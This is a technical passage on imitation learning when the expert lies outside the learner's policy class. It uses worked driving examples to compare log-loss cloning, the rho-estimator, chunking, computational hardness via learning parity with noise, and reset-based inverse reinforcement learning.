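Suppose a car passes ten junctions, each with an officer who signals "go" 90% of the time and "hold" otherwise. The expert obeys the signals. The learner cannot read them and has only two policies. It can drive through every junction, or creep through every junction and give way to anyone there. The car earns a point at each junction unless it drives through on a "hold" signal.

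In one version of the task, each officer decides separately. In the other, a procession takes place on one day in ten, and all ten officers hold traffic that day.

| Measure | Driving through, separate signals | Driving through, procession | Creeping, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Deviation probability | 0.65 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1.30 | 0.2 | 2 |
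| Gap in return, out of 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The L1 distance does not depend on whether mistakes fall on the same day. This makes it suitable when the reward is summed over junctions, where the gap is at most 10/2 times the distance. Here that bound is 1, which is the actual gap in both versions. The bound from the deviation probability allows for one mistake losing all ten points, so it is 6.5 with separate signals and 1 with the procession. If the car instead earned a single point for a trip without any violation, the gap would be 0.65 with separate signals and 0.1 with the procession. The deviation probability equals the gap in each case, while the L1 distance is the same in both versions.

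Creeping never matches the expert's action but earns the same return, so misspecification error is zero when measured by true return, even though all three distances to the closest policy are positive. As in the two-state task, cloning with a loss that counts disagreements picks the worse policy, which here is driving through. The resulting one-point gap is due to objective mismatch.

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) argues that a student's outputs can also move closer to the teacher's without its performance on the task improving. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore base another measure, policy completeness error, on comparable performance instead of matching actions.

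### What "irreducible" depends on

The smallest squared Hellinger distance from Π to the expert depends on the expert, the policy class and the environment, and engineers can change all three. Rohatgi and colleagues call this distance irreducible, but it is fixed only when all three are.

Suppose a worn clutch makes creeping impossible. Misspecification error in return rises from 0 to 1, but the smallest distances stay the same because driving through was already the closest policy. Now suppose the car can also wait at junctions, and that on procession days a crowd is visible just after the first junction. A learner that remembers the crowd makes only the first mistake, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.1 and the L1 distance from 0.2 to 0.02, while the deviation probability stays at 0.1. With separate signals, this memory would not help. A camera that reads the signals and a policy that uses them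 would reduce every measure to zero in both versions.

Changing the expert can also help. If two states look alike to the learner but the expert acts similarly in both, confusing them does little harm. Song and colleagues trained humanoid experts under different amounts of motor noise and had learners imitate them in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise than this had more predictable actions, and their imitators got substantially more reward than imitators of the expert trained at 0.2. The advantage was smaller for a simulated dog and disappeared when the environment had no motor noise.

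### The price of a larger class

A larger class can contain a policy closer to the expert, but the learner needs more data to find it. For the best estimator they study, which is too slow for large networks, Rohatgi and colleagues bound the squared Hellinger distance by a constant times

ln(|Π|/δ)/n + the smallest squared distance in Π.

Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If a sensor has ten possible readings and a policy stores one of two actions for every sequence of the last L readings, there are 10^L sequences, so ln|Π| is 10^L · ln 2. The smallest distances in this table are assumed for illustration, and the totals leave out constants and δ.

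| Readings remembered | ln\|Π\| | Smallest squared distance | Total, 1,000 demonstrations | Total, 100,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 69 | 0.10 | **0.17** | 0.10 |
| 3 | 693 | 0.05 | 0.74 | **0.06** |
| 4 | 6,931 | 0.04 | 6.97 | 0.11 |

With 1,000 demonstrations, the total is smallest when the policy remembers two readings, and a fourth would make the bound useless. With 100,000, remembering three is worthwhile. Each extra reading adds much less finite-sample error for a neural network, because the network shares weights across sequences instead of storing each one separately. But extra inputs can still lead to latching or causal confusion, and this formula does not predict either for ordinary cloning.

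### Stopping instead of guessing

A learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere could hand over control when it is unsure. *Learning When to Stop* studies this as selective imitation. The learner sees the expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the states in a test environment. The paper's algorithm, SeqRejectron, chooses a main policy and a few other policies, called validators, that all fit the demonstrations well. The learner follows the main policy until any validator disagrees with it, then stops.

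When the expert lies outside Π, validators may disagree even in familiar situations, so using more of them causes more unnecessary stops. Let Δ be the smallest deviation probability in the class, counting the worse of the two environments. With unlimited data and K validators, the paper's bounds on the stopping rate in training and on the loss before stopping in the test environment, as a share of the largest possible loss, both become

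(K + 1)Δ + 1/K.

For Δ = 0.01, ten validators are best and the bound is 0.21. For Δ = 0.0001, 100 validators lower the bound to 0.02. Making the class 100 times more accurate therefore tightens the bound only about tenfold.

Stopping doesn't solve the problem of the unseen hand signal. The validators come from the same class as the main policy, so they cannot observe the signal either, and a change in it does not make them disagree. With separate signals, Δ is 0.65 and the bound exceeds 1.

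In the paper's experiment, the learner trained on a simulated lunar lander without wind and was then tested in a sideways wind. A simplified version of the algorithm, with three validators, rarely handed over control in calm conditions but did so much more often in the wind. This is evidence that validators can detect unfamiliar conditions, but the experiment did not test a learner with a missing sensor or too small a network.

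## How representation error grows with task length

An algorithm that must output a member of Π cannot get closer to the expert than the closest member is. It can end up much further away, and with log loss the distance can grow with the length of the task even if the closest member stays equally close. Rohatgi and colleagues study this growth through guarantees of the form

D²(π̂) ≤ C_apx · ε² + a term that vanishes as demonstrations accumulate.

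D²(π) is the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories of π and those of the expert, on a scale from 0 to 2, and ε² is its smallest value in the class. The approximation ratio C_apx is the multiple of ε² at which the learner's D² can remain, however many demonstrations it has. In the two-state task, log loss gave a D² of 1.21 times ε². In a long task, the multiple can reach the thousands.

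With unlimited data, any excess over the floor is objective mismatch, measured here by distance instead of return. This excess can still reduce return, because when the state records the full history, some reward function makes the earlier bound of 4R · D² for a deterministic expert tight up to logarithmic factors. For a realizable expert the floor is zero, so any multiple of it is also zero, which is consistent with the horizon-free guarantee for log loss in that case.

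### A good policy that log loss rejects

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that log-loss cloning can end at a squared distance of order ε²H, even with a class of only two policies. With ε² = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, that is of order 0.1. In a driving example, suppose each trip has 1,000 decisions and the weather doesn't change during it. Half of all trips are wet, one in 20,000 is snowy and the rest are dry. The expert drives normally on dry and wet trips, but takes a special snow action at every decision on snowy trips.

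Policy A copies the expert perfectly on dry and wet trips, but on snowy trips it takes the snow action with probability only 0.1 at each decision. Policy B copies the expert perfectly on dry and snowy trips, but on wet trips it gets the first decision wrong with probability 0.2.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trips on which it departs from the expert | 0.00005 | 0.1 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | **0.0001** | 0.106 |
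| Average log loss per trip | 0.115 | **0.112** |

Policy A is by far the better imitator, but cloning with unlimited data picks policy B because its log loss is slightly lower.

Once a trip has gone wrong, further mistakes affect log loss much more than Hellinger distance. In snow, policy A almost certainly departs from the expert within the first few decisions. Later mistakes then add almost nothing to the Hellinger distance, because policy A's trajectories already have almost nothing in common with the expert's. Log loss adds another 2.3 at every decision and reaches about 2,303 by the end of the trip. The factor H comes from counting the same failure at every decision in this way. Policy B's log loss on a wet trip is only 0.22, so one snowy trip under policy A outweighs more than 10,000 wet trips under policy B.

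More demonstrations only make the two averages more precise, and cloning does better here with few of them. A set of 1,000 trips has a 95 per cent chance of containing no snow, in which case policy A fits the recordings perfectly and cloning picks it. If the set contains a single snowy trip, that trip adds 2,303 to policy A's total, while the roughly 500 wet trips add only about 112 to policy B's, so cloning picks policy B. With enough data, the share of snowy trips approaches its true value and cloning picks policy B almost every time.

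### What the ratio depends on

The density-ratio bound W is the largest value of π_E(a | s)/π(a | s) over all policies in the class, all states and all actions. In the driving example W is 10, because policy A gives the expert's snow action a probability of 0.1. For log-loss cloning, Rohatgi and colleagues prove an approximation ratio of order

H ln W / δ,

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. A cruder argument that compares whole trajectories would give W^H, which is 10^1000 in the example.

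If W is infinite, the worst-case ratio is infinite too, because log loss is infinite for any policy that gives probability zero to even one recorded action, however good the policy is otherwise. Networks that end in a softmax never output an exact zero. For the linear language models that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse, W is at most the number of tokens times e^(2b), where b limits the size of the scores that enter the softmax. With 50,000 tokens and b = 5, ln W is at most about 21, so in a text of 1,000 tokens the horizon contributes much more to the ratio than ln W does.

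The factor 1/δ accounts for unlucky samples, such as the 5 per cent of 1,000-trip datasets that happen to include snow. Another version of the bound drops 1/δ from the ratio but adds a finite-sample term of order H ln W · ln(1/δ)/n. In the driving example, with 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this term is about 7, which makes the bound uninformative because the squared distance cannot exceed 2.

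Cross-validation removes the factor with a smaller drawback. For δ = 0.01, the method splits the demonstrations into about 11 parts, trains one policy on each of five parts, and uses the other six to choose among the five candidates, with a rule that limits the influence of any single trip. With 1,000 trips in each part, the method misses policy A only if all five training parts contain snow, which happens with probability of about 3 in 10 million. With vast amounts of data, however, every part contains snow and all five candidates are likely to be policy B, so the ratio is still of order H ln W.

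Smoothing deals with large values of W. It requires the probability that the expert gave to each recorded action, which a teacher model can supply and a human driver cannot. The loss at each decision becomes

−ln[(1 − λ) π(a | s) + λ π_E(a | s)], with λ = 1/(H²n).

For 1,000 decisions and 10,000 demonstrations, λ is 10⁻¹⁰, so a policy's log loss at any one decision can exceed the expert's by at most about 23. This replaces an infinite ln W with 23. It doesn't help policy A, whose loss is only 2.3 per decision but adds up over 1,000 decisions.

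### A barrier for losses that add up over decisions

Both remedies leave the factor H in place. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a ratio below order H if it fixes its policy one decision at a time, choosing each rule using only the expert's behaviour up to that decision. This holds even if the learner knows that behaviour exactly. Minimising any sum of per-decision losses is learning of this kind when the rules for different decisions share no parameters.

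The proof uses a guessing game. The expert has a secret string of H bits and outputs it in response to every prompt. For each position, the learner must choose a complete string as its guess, and its policy outputs the bit that the guess has at that position. The policy fails if the prompt matches any of the guesses. A learner that used the secret string at every position would fail on only one of the 2^H possible prompts. But at position h the learner has seen only the first h bits, so it has to guess the rest. The next bit contradicts the guess half the time, and the learner must then switch to a new string. It ends up with about H/2 different strings, so it fails on about H/2 prompts.

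This example is weak because its errors are tiny. For H = 20, the best policy fails on one prompt in 1,048,576, and the step-by-step learner fails on about ten in the same number. Neither failure rate would matter in practice. The proof uses a misspecification of 2^(−H), so the theorem does not rule out a per-decision loss that works well whenever the floor is large enough to notice. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a stronger construction as an open technical question. The driving example is more worrying, because a floor of 0.0001 leads to a distance of 0.106 under log loss. However, that example covers only log loss.

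Neural networks also share parameters across decisions, which weakens the link between the theorem and ordinary training.

### Limiting the weight of one episode

The ρ-estimator, a method that Rohatgi and colleagues adapt from the statisticians Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé, scores whole episodes. Take a policy π, a rival π′ and one recorded trajectory, and let x be the probability of the recorded actions under π divided by their probability under π′. The trajectory then counts against π by

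τ(x) = (1 − √x) / (1 + √x),

which always lies between −1 and 1. For each policy, the estimator adds these scores over all demonstrations and finds the rival that gives the highest total. It returns the policy for which this highest total is smallest. The method is fully offline and needs no knowledge of the dynamics, because the probabilities of moving between states cancel in x.

In 100,000 trips, about 5 are snowy and 50,000 are wet. They count against the two policies as follows.

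| Method | Snowy trips, against policy A | Wet trips, against policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 11,513 | 11,157 |
| ρ-estimator | 5 | 2,786 |

Given the same recordings and policy class, the ρ-estimator therefore picks policy A by a wide margin. In general, its approximation ratio is a constant that does not depend on the horizon, and its finite-sample term is of the same order as that of log loss for a realizable expert.

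The constant in the proof is 68. In the driving example, this guarantees a squared distance of at most 0.0068 with unlimited data, compared with 0.106 for log loss. But squared distance never exceeds 2, so the guarantee is uninformative if the floor is above 2/68, or about 0.03. The true constant is probably smaller, but a small language model that imitates a much larger one over long texts could easily have a floor above 0.03. Rohatgi and colleagues question whether this notion of misspecification is meaningful for pre-training.

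The ρ-estimator is also hard to compute. Log loss is a sum over decisions, so its gradient is easy to estimate from a random batch. The ρ-estimator instead multiplies H probability ratios before applying τ, and evaluating each candidate policy requires a search for the policy that scores best against it. On long texts, τ would also provide little gradient signal. If two networks' probabilities for a text differ by a factor of e²⁰, the score is almost exactly 1 or −1, and small changes to either network barely change it.

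A learner that knows the expert's probabilities can compare each policy with the expert directly, so it does not need to search for rivals. It can also smooth whole trajectories by maximising the sum of ln[P_π + P_E], where P_π and P_E are the probabilities that the policy and the expert give to all the recorded actions of an episode. A snowy trip then lowers policy A's score by at most ln 2, or 0.69, instead of 2,303. Both methods have a constant ratio, while smoothing each decision separately leaves a factor of H. But both still use products of probabilities over the whole episode, and Rohatgi and colleagues do not expect either to be efficient in general.

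Limiting the weight of an episode also helps under a different measure, the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(P_π/P_E) over the student's own trajectories. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) considers a teacher that provides its full action probabilities along its own trajectories. A student that minimises the total divergence on those trajectories can have a ratio of order B², up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds how much unusually bad trajectories contribute to the average. In the paper's main case, capping each trajectory's contribution at 1 reduces the ratio to order B, but B can itself grow with the horizon.

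### A tournament with known dynamics

STILE, the algorithm of Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, also avoids a ratio that grows with the horizon. It builds on the Scheffé tournament, a statistical method for choosing between two distributions using the set of outcomes to which one gives more probability than the other. When the method compares two policies, the outcomes are state–action pairs, and it chooses the policy that better predicts what share of the expert's recorded pairs fall in that set.

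STILE's bound is 3/(1 − γ) times the smallest L1 distance between the expert and any policy in the class, so it grows only linearly with the horizon. In the driving example, if the state records the trip so far, the L1 distance to the expert is about 0.0001 for policy A and 0.2 for policy B. If 1/(1 − γ) is 1,000, STILE would lose at most about 0.3 points out of 1,000 with unlimited data, while policy B can lose 100.

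Unlike the ρ-estimator, STILE requires the dynamics to compute how often each policy reaches each state. These dynamics are known for a language model, but even a two-token vocabulary allows 2^1000 texts of 1,000 tokens, so it is impossible to list the distributions that STILE compares.

### Paying for a smaller ratio with computation

Chunking is a compromise between log loss and the ρ-estimator. Rohatgi and colleagues divide a text of H tokens into blocks of K tokens and apply a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator to each block. A single failure can then count once per block instead of once per token, so the ratio falls from order H to order H/K. They prove this for linear language models with a two-token vocabulary. The learned policy may lie outside the original class.

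The running time rises steeply with K. If the model's weights and features have bounded size, it is polynomial in H for any fixed K, but the degree of the polynomial grows with K. The number of demonstrations grows along with the running time. If K is the cube root of H, the ratio is of order H^(2/3) and the running time is exponential in roughly H^(2/3). For 1,000 tokens, this means blocks of 10, a ratio of order 100, and a running time of order e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³ operations, before constants and logarithmic factors.

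A better algorithm might reduce this extra error, but probably couldn't eliminate it. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm with a much smaller ratio could be used to solve learning parity with noise (LPN), a problem that some cryptography relies on. In LPN, someone secretly chooses some of the n positions in a string of bits. Each example is a random string with an extra bit indicating whether the chosen positions contain an odd or even number of ones, but this bit is wrong with a fixed probability. The task is to distinguish these examples from strings paired with random bits. Linear algebra can find the secret positions from little more than n examples if there is no noise, but the fastest known algorithm for the noisy problem takes time 2^(O(n/log n)).

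The reduction from LPN to imitation uses the random string as the prompt, and the expert answers with H tokens. Each token gives the correct parity only slightly more often than a coin flip would, but a majority vote over all H tokens recovers it reliably. Because each token is nearly random, a linear model with small weights can imitate the expert well on most prompts, which keeps the floor low. A learner whose error came within a small multiple of this floor would produce answers that reveal the parity, and so would solve LPN.

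The theorem assumes that LPN takes time 2^(n^(1−o(1))), meaning that the exponent grows faster than any power of n below the first. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm for linear language models can guarantee a ratio as small as

e^((ln max(d, H))^(1−c))

for any fixed c > 0, where d is the number of features. This expression grows more slowly than any power of H or d, but faster than any power of their logarithms. A constant ratio is therefore out of reach for efficient algorithms in general, even if they may output policies outside the class. A ratio of √H is still possible as far as the theorem goes. The theorem also does not cover learners that receive the expert's probabilities.

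### The hardness assumption after October 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI released a refutation in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Many hardness results assumed this hypothesis and have lost their support. The imitation theorem doesn't depend on it, because it assumes the hardness of LPN.

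That assumption already allows for the fastest known LPN algorithm, which is faster than exponential in the same sense as the new algorithms, so their speed alone does not contradict it. Nor does a 2^o(N) algorithm for 3-SAT with N variables automatically give a faster one for LPN. A straightforward translation of LPN into 3-SAT uses on the order of n² variables, because each of roughly n examples needs up to n extra variables to compute its parity. The resulting running time is 2^o(n²), while trying every possible secret takes only about 2^n. The assumption would be false if 3-SAT had a much faster algorithm, such as one running in time 2^(N^0.4), because the same translation would then solve LPN in about 2^(n^0.8).

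LPN's hardness did not follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the first place, because that hypothesis concerned the hardest instances of a problem, while LPN concerns random ones. Whether the hardness of random instances can be derived from the hardness of the hardest ones is a central open question, according to *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The theorem therefore stands as a conditional result.

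The condition deserves somewhat less confidence than before, though, because much of the case for it is that years of effort have produced no faster algorithm, and people believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis for similar reasons. If LPN turns out to be easier than assumed, part of the theorem could still hold. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a weaker assumption, with n^(1/2+c′) in the exponent for some c′ > 0, still rules out some ratios that grow faster than any power of ln H. The order-H failure of log loss and the constant ratio of the ρ-estimator do not depend on any hardness assumption.

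### When log loss is safe

Log loss has no problem with length if some policy in the class is close to the expert in χ²-divergence. This is the average, over the expert's trajectories, of P_E/P_π, minus 1. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a result of Foster and colleagues that bounds the squared Hellinger distance of log-loss cloning by a constant times

ln(|Π|/δ)/n + the smallest χ²-divergence in the class,

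with no explicit H. The divergence is small only if the policy keeps a reasonable probability of reproducing whole expert trajectories, including rare ones. Policy A reproduces a snowy trip with probability 10^(−1000), so its divergence is astronomically large. If it took the snow action with probability 0.9993 at each decision, it would reproduce about half of all snowy trips. Its divergence would be about 0.00005, its average log loss would fall from 0.115 to about 0.000035, and cloning would pick it.

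Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that the growth with H is an artefact of measuring error in Hellinger distance. They instead use the forward KL divergence between distributions over whole sequences, which is the average of ln(P_E/P_π) over the expert's trajectories. With unlimited data, minimising log loss also minimises this divergence, so the approximation ratio can be as close to 1 as desired, regardless of H. The horizon then affects only the finite-sample term, which more data can shrink.

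The mathematics is sound, but "artefact" is too strong. In the driving example, the KL divergence is 0.115 for policy A and 0.112 for policy B, so policy B is the best in the class by this measure and log loss adds no multiple to the lowest achievable error. But policy B departs from the expert on one trip in ten, and policy A on one in 20,000. If a single mistake forfeits the trip's only point, choosing policy B over policy A loses about 0.1 points per trip, whichever measure is used. Under KL, this loss appears in the floor, which rises from 0.0001 to 0.112, instead of in the ratio.

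### Do all offline methods compound?

The ρ-estimator is an offline algorithm whose ratio of error to the floor stays constant as the task gets longer. If compounding means that this ratio grows, the ρ-estimator is a counterexample to Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' claim that "all" offline algorithms suffer from compounding errors under misspecification. The claim fits log-loss cloning much better, and that is usually the method people have in mind in practice.

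But the lowest error that any policy in the class can achieve can also grow with the horizon. Suppose every policy in the class is deterministic and even the best one disagrees with a deterministic expert with probability one in a million at each decision.

| Horizon H | Floor ε² | Limit with C_apx = 68 | Limit with C_apx = H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.0014 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
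| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.14 | 2.0 |

At 1,000 decisions, the learner's trajectories can have almost nothing in common with the expert's if the ratio is H, but they stay fairly close if the ratio is constant. At 10 decisions, the proven constant of 68 is no improvement because it is larger than H. If every decision can earn a point and every mistake is fatal, the return lost by the best policy grows with the square of the horizon, and no offline algorithm can prevent this. When only some mistakes are fatal, the learner cannot tell which ones from recordings without rewards, but it may find out by practising in the environment.

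Offline learning can also fail for reasons unrelated to task length. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that it can fail under misspecification even when H = 1, where the single action is a complete answer. The expert may almost never give the kind of answer that the student can learn, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of it. Their analysis concerns reward, so closeness in Hellinger distance is not enough to determine whether offline learning succeeds.

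They also compared two kinds of expert for supervised fine-tuning. The first was the student's own base model after reinforcement learning, so the student's class certainly contained it. The student matched this expert on arithmetic puzzles and school mathematics. The second was the reference solutions for the puzzles or, for school mathematics, a far larger model that solves over 95 per cent of the problems. The student fell well short of these experts. The result supports misspecification as a cause of the gap, although the larger model also sets a higher standard and its answers differ in style from the student's. The experiments did not vary answer length, so they do not show how fast the ratio grows in practice.

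The expert, class and environment fix the floor, but the ratio of a learner's error to that floor depends on its algorithm and computing budget. In the driving example, log loss gives an error about 1,000 times the floor, while the ρ-estimator guarantees at most 68 times the floor with enough data. The best ratio an efficient algorithm can guarantee is unknown even for linear language models, and Liu and colleagues leave the corresponding question open for reverse KL.

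## Practising in the environment when the expert cannot be copied

Recordings of an expert do not show what happens after a mistake the expert never made. A learner that can copy the expert rarely needs this information, but one that cannot avoid some mistakes needs to know which are serious. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that such a learner has to act in the environment to find out.

Suppose a trip has 100 decisions and a car earns a point for each decision it spends in its lane. At decision 20, the expert takes a sharp bend with a steering angle of 12 degrees, but the learner's worn steering allows only 10 or 15. At 10 degrees, the car slides into a ditch and loses the remaining 80 points. At 15 degrees, it clips the inside kerb, loses one point and returns to its lane. Cloning with squared error picks 10 degrees because that is closer to 12. Of the 80 lost points, one is misspecification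 error, because the learner would lose it even at 15 degrees, and the other 79 are objective mismatch. More recordings of the expert would not help, because the expert never took the bend at either angle.

On a practice drive at the first angle, the car spends 80 decisions in places the expert never visited, compared with only one on a drive at the second. A reward function that scores the expert's positions above the learner's will therefore penalise the first drive far more.

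A learner that practises in the environment can see where a mistake leads, but it cannot see the true reward. In the two-state task, the episode ends after one decision, so the learner could not find out through practice which mistake loses more reward.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove a related limit on offline learning. If a learner can represent the expert's value function but perhaps not the expert's policy, the number of recordings it needs can grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class. Their remedy also requires querying the expert.

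### A task that defeats practice

Practice can take far too long. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues rely on a lower bound from *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023). For any horizon H and any number C up to 2^H, there is a class of C policies and a family of tasks in which every algorithm needs on the order of C queries to get within 1/4 of the best return, which is 1. The algorithm can query the environment for the reward and next state after any action in any state, and can query an oracle for the expert's Q-value.

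Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, describes the construction:

1. The learner moves through a tree by going left or right at each decision.
2. In the second-to-last layer there is one secret state, where one of the two actions earns a point. Nothing more can be earned after that state.
3. Every other state in that layer leads at random to one of about 2^H final states. Each final state has its own correct action, which earns a point.
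4. The expert knows every correct final action, so it earns 1 by almost any route.
5. Each policy in the learner's class plays a fixed sequence of actions, whatever state it is in. One of these sequences reaches the secret state and takes the right action there, so it also earns 1.

The oracle does not help in the early layers because the expert can still earn the point after either action, so both actions have a Q-value of 1. The learner must either check the candidates for the secret state one by one or learn the correct actions for a large share of the final states. With 41 decisions, there are 2^40, or about a trillion, possible sequences, and each query rules out one or two of them. If the class contained the expert, a method that queries the expert would need a number of episodes that grows with ln|Π|, which is about 28 for a trillion policies.

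The best policy in the class gets the same return as the expert, so misspecification error in return is zero. Li concludes that no algorithm can always get close to the best return in the class with a reasonable number of queries. Guarantees based on trajectory distance, such as that of the ρ-estimator, still hold because they are very weak here. If the expert always goes left until the final state, even the closest policy in the class departs from it in about half of all episodes.

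The theorem assumes that the algorithm is given the true reward and the expert's values. Recordings provide less information, so Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also apply the theorem to imitation from recordings. This step requires that the expert's route not reveal the secret state. An expert that always goes left meets this condition unless the secret state is on the far left, but an expert that followed the secret route would reveal it in one demonstration.

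In the earlier tree with a single rewarded leaf, starting practice from the expert's states made the search easy because the learner could follow the expert's path to the end. Here, the expert's path ends in states where the learner can only guess.

### Policy completeness error

An efficient algorithm therefore needs an assumption that excludes such tasks or limits what it promises in them. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues base theirs on policy completeness error, which for a current policy π, a reward function r and a distribution ρ of states is

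ε(π, r, ρ) = E_{s∼ρ}[max over a of A_r^π(s, a)] − max over π′ in Π of E_{s∼ρ, a∼π′}[A_r^π(s, a)].

Here A_r^π is the advantage under reward r. The first term is the average gain from taking the best action in each state for one decision and then following π. The second is the largest average gain from letting a single policy in the class choose that one action instead. The reward changes during training, so the overall error ε_Π is the largest value of this difference over all policies in Π and all reward functions in the reward class R. ε_Π lies between 0 and H.

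In the task with ten junctions, an officer signals "hold" 10 per cent of the time, and the learner cannot read the signals. Suppose the learner currently drives through every junction. Under the true reward, taking the best action in each state would gain a point at one junction in ten, an average of 0.1 per junction. Creeping everywhere gains the same average, so the error is zero even though creeping never matches the expert's action. If a worn clutch rules out creeping, no policy in the class can improve on driving through, and the error is 0.1. Over ten junctions this adds up to one point, exactly the learner's gap to the expert.

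ε_Π also depends on the choice of reward class. Suppose R includes a function that gives one point for each action that matches the expert's. If the best policy in Π matches 90 per cent of the expert's actions, ε_Π is at least 0.1 even when creeping is available. A wide reward class protects the learner against more possible rewards, but it can make the policy class look worse than it is under the true reward.

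### How GUITAR trains a policy

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues build the algorithm GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets) around this condition. Before training, the engineer chooses a reset distribution, the states from which practice starts. These can come from the expert's recordings, another source, or a mixture. Each round then has the usual two steps of inverse reinforcement learning.

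1. **Reward update.** The algorithm moves the reward function towards one that scores the expert above the learner, but keeps it close to the previous round's function. This prevents the reward from swinging back and forth as the learner changes.
2. **Policy search.** The algorithm improves the policy under the new reward with Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), a method from 2003. Like MMDP, the algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, PSDP works backwards from the last decision. At each decision, it places the learner in reset states and chooses the rule in Π that earns the most when the rules already chosen control the rest of the episode.

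After the last round, GUITAR returns the policy with the lowest validation error. With neural networks, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm replaces PSDP, and gradient steps on a classifier update the reward. If all the reset states come from the expert, the theoretical version is close to MMDP. GUITAR adds a free choice of reset states and an analysis that covers experts outside the policy class.

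### What the bound guarantees

For practice from the expert's states and unlimited demonstrations, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that

J(π_E) − J(π̄) ≤ H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H·√(ln|R|/n).

Here π̄ picks one of the policies from the n training rounds at random for each episode, and ε measures how far the policy search falls short.

The proof of the bound first replaces the true reward with the learned ones. The reward updates limit the resulting error to H·√(ln|R|/n). Under a learned reward, the gap is the expert's average advantage at the states it visits, summed over decisions. The best available action has at least as large an advantage. By the definition of ε_Π, that advantage is at most ε_Π more than the policy class can gain, and PSDP stops only when the class can gain no more than Hε at any decision. Summing ε_Π + Hε over H decisions gives the first two terms.

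**Misspecification, H·ε_Π.** More practice and more training rounds leave this term unchanged, but a different reset distribution can change it.

The **policy optimisation** term is H²·ε, and more practice reduces ε. H is squared because the search may leave an error of up to Hε at each of H decisions.

The **reward regret** term, H·√(ln|R|/n), bounds the error of the outer search over reward functions. Here n is the number of training rounds, not demonstrations, so more computation can reduce the term without new demonstrations.

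No policy can lose more than H points, so the bound is informative only if it is below H. This requires ε_Π well below 1, ε well below 1/H and n well above ln|R|. The table gives the terms for H = 100 and 1,000 candidate reward functions.

| ε_Π | ε | Rounds n | Misspecification | Policy optimisation | Reward regret | Bound, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 26.3 | 226 |
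| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 8.3 | 118 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 8.3 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 2.6 | 8.6 |

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call a class approximately policy complete if ε_Π stays below a constant as the horizon grows, and they suggest setting ε to 1/H. With both, the bound is linear in H, but it can still exceed the whole return, as the first two rows show.

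With N recorded state–action pairs from the expert, the bound has a further term of about H·√(ln(|R|/δ)/N), where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For 1,000 pairs, 1,000 reward functions and δ = 0.05, this term adds about 10 points. The size of the policy class also affects the finite-sample bound, but only through a correction to the misspecification term.

The misspecification term can also grow faster than linearly in the horizon H, because ε_Π may itself depend on H. Suppose every policy in the class makes a fatal mistake with probability 0.001 at each decision, and the expert never does. The best action then gains about 0.001 times the number of points still available. For H = 100, ε_Π is about 0.049 and the term is 4.9 points. For H = 200, ε_Π is about 0.094 and the term is 19 points, nearly four times as large. GUITAR therefore avoids quadratic growth from misspecification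 only if ε_Π stays bounded as H grows.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores how well a policy can recover from mistakes. No policy can recover from a mistake on a cliff, but approximate policy completeness does not capture this, because it averages over the reset states, while recovery depends on the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The H²·ε term is therefore the same for a mountain road as for a road with a wide verge, where the learner can steer back and small search errors do little harm. They also leave open whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure when the learner cannot do what the expert does.

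A richer policy class does not always lower ε_Π. It may contain better improvements, but ε_Π is a maximum over current policies, and an added policy may be harder to improve. *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound without this problem. Its algorithm, SMILING, trains one diffusion model on the expert's states and another on the learner's, and penalises states that fit the learner's model better than the expert's. The misspecification error is the smallest divergence from the estimated expert distribution that any policy in the class achieves, so adding policies cannot increase it. The bound multiplies this error by H when either the expert's or the learner's total cost varies little between episodes. However, Wu and colleagues assume that reinforcement learning finds a nearly optimal policy in every round, which can take exponentially many episodes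 without helpful starting states.

### Where practice should start

Practising from the expert's states makes sense if the learner can reach them and continue as the expert would. Under misspecification, it may be unable to do one or the other. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get there. A robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch needed to insert it.

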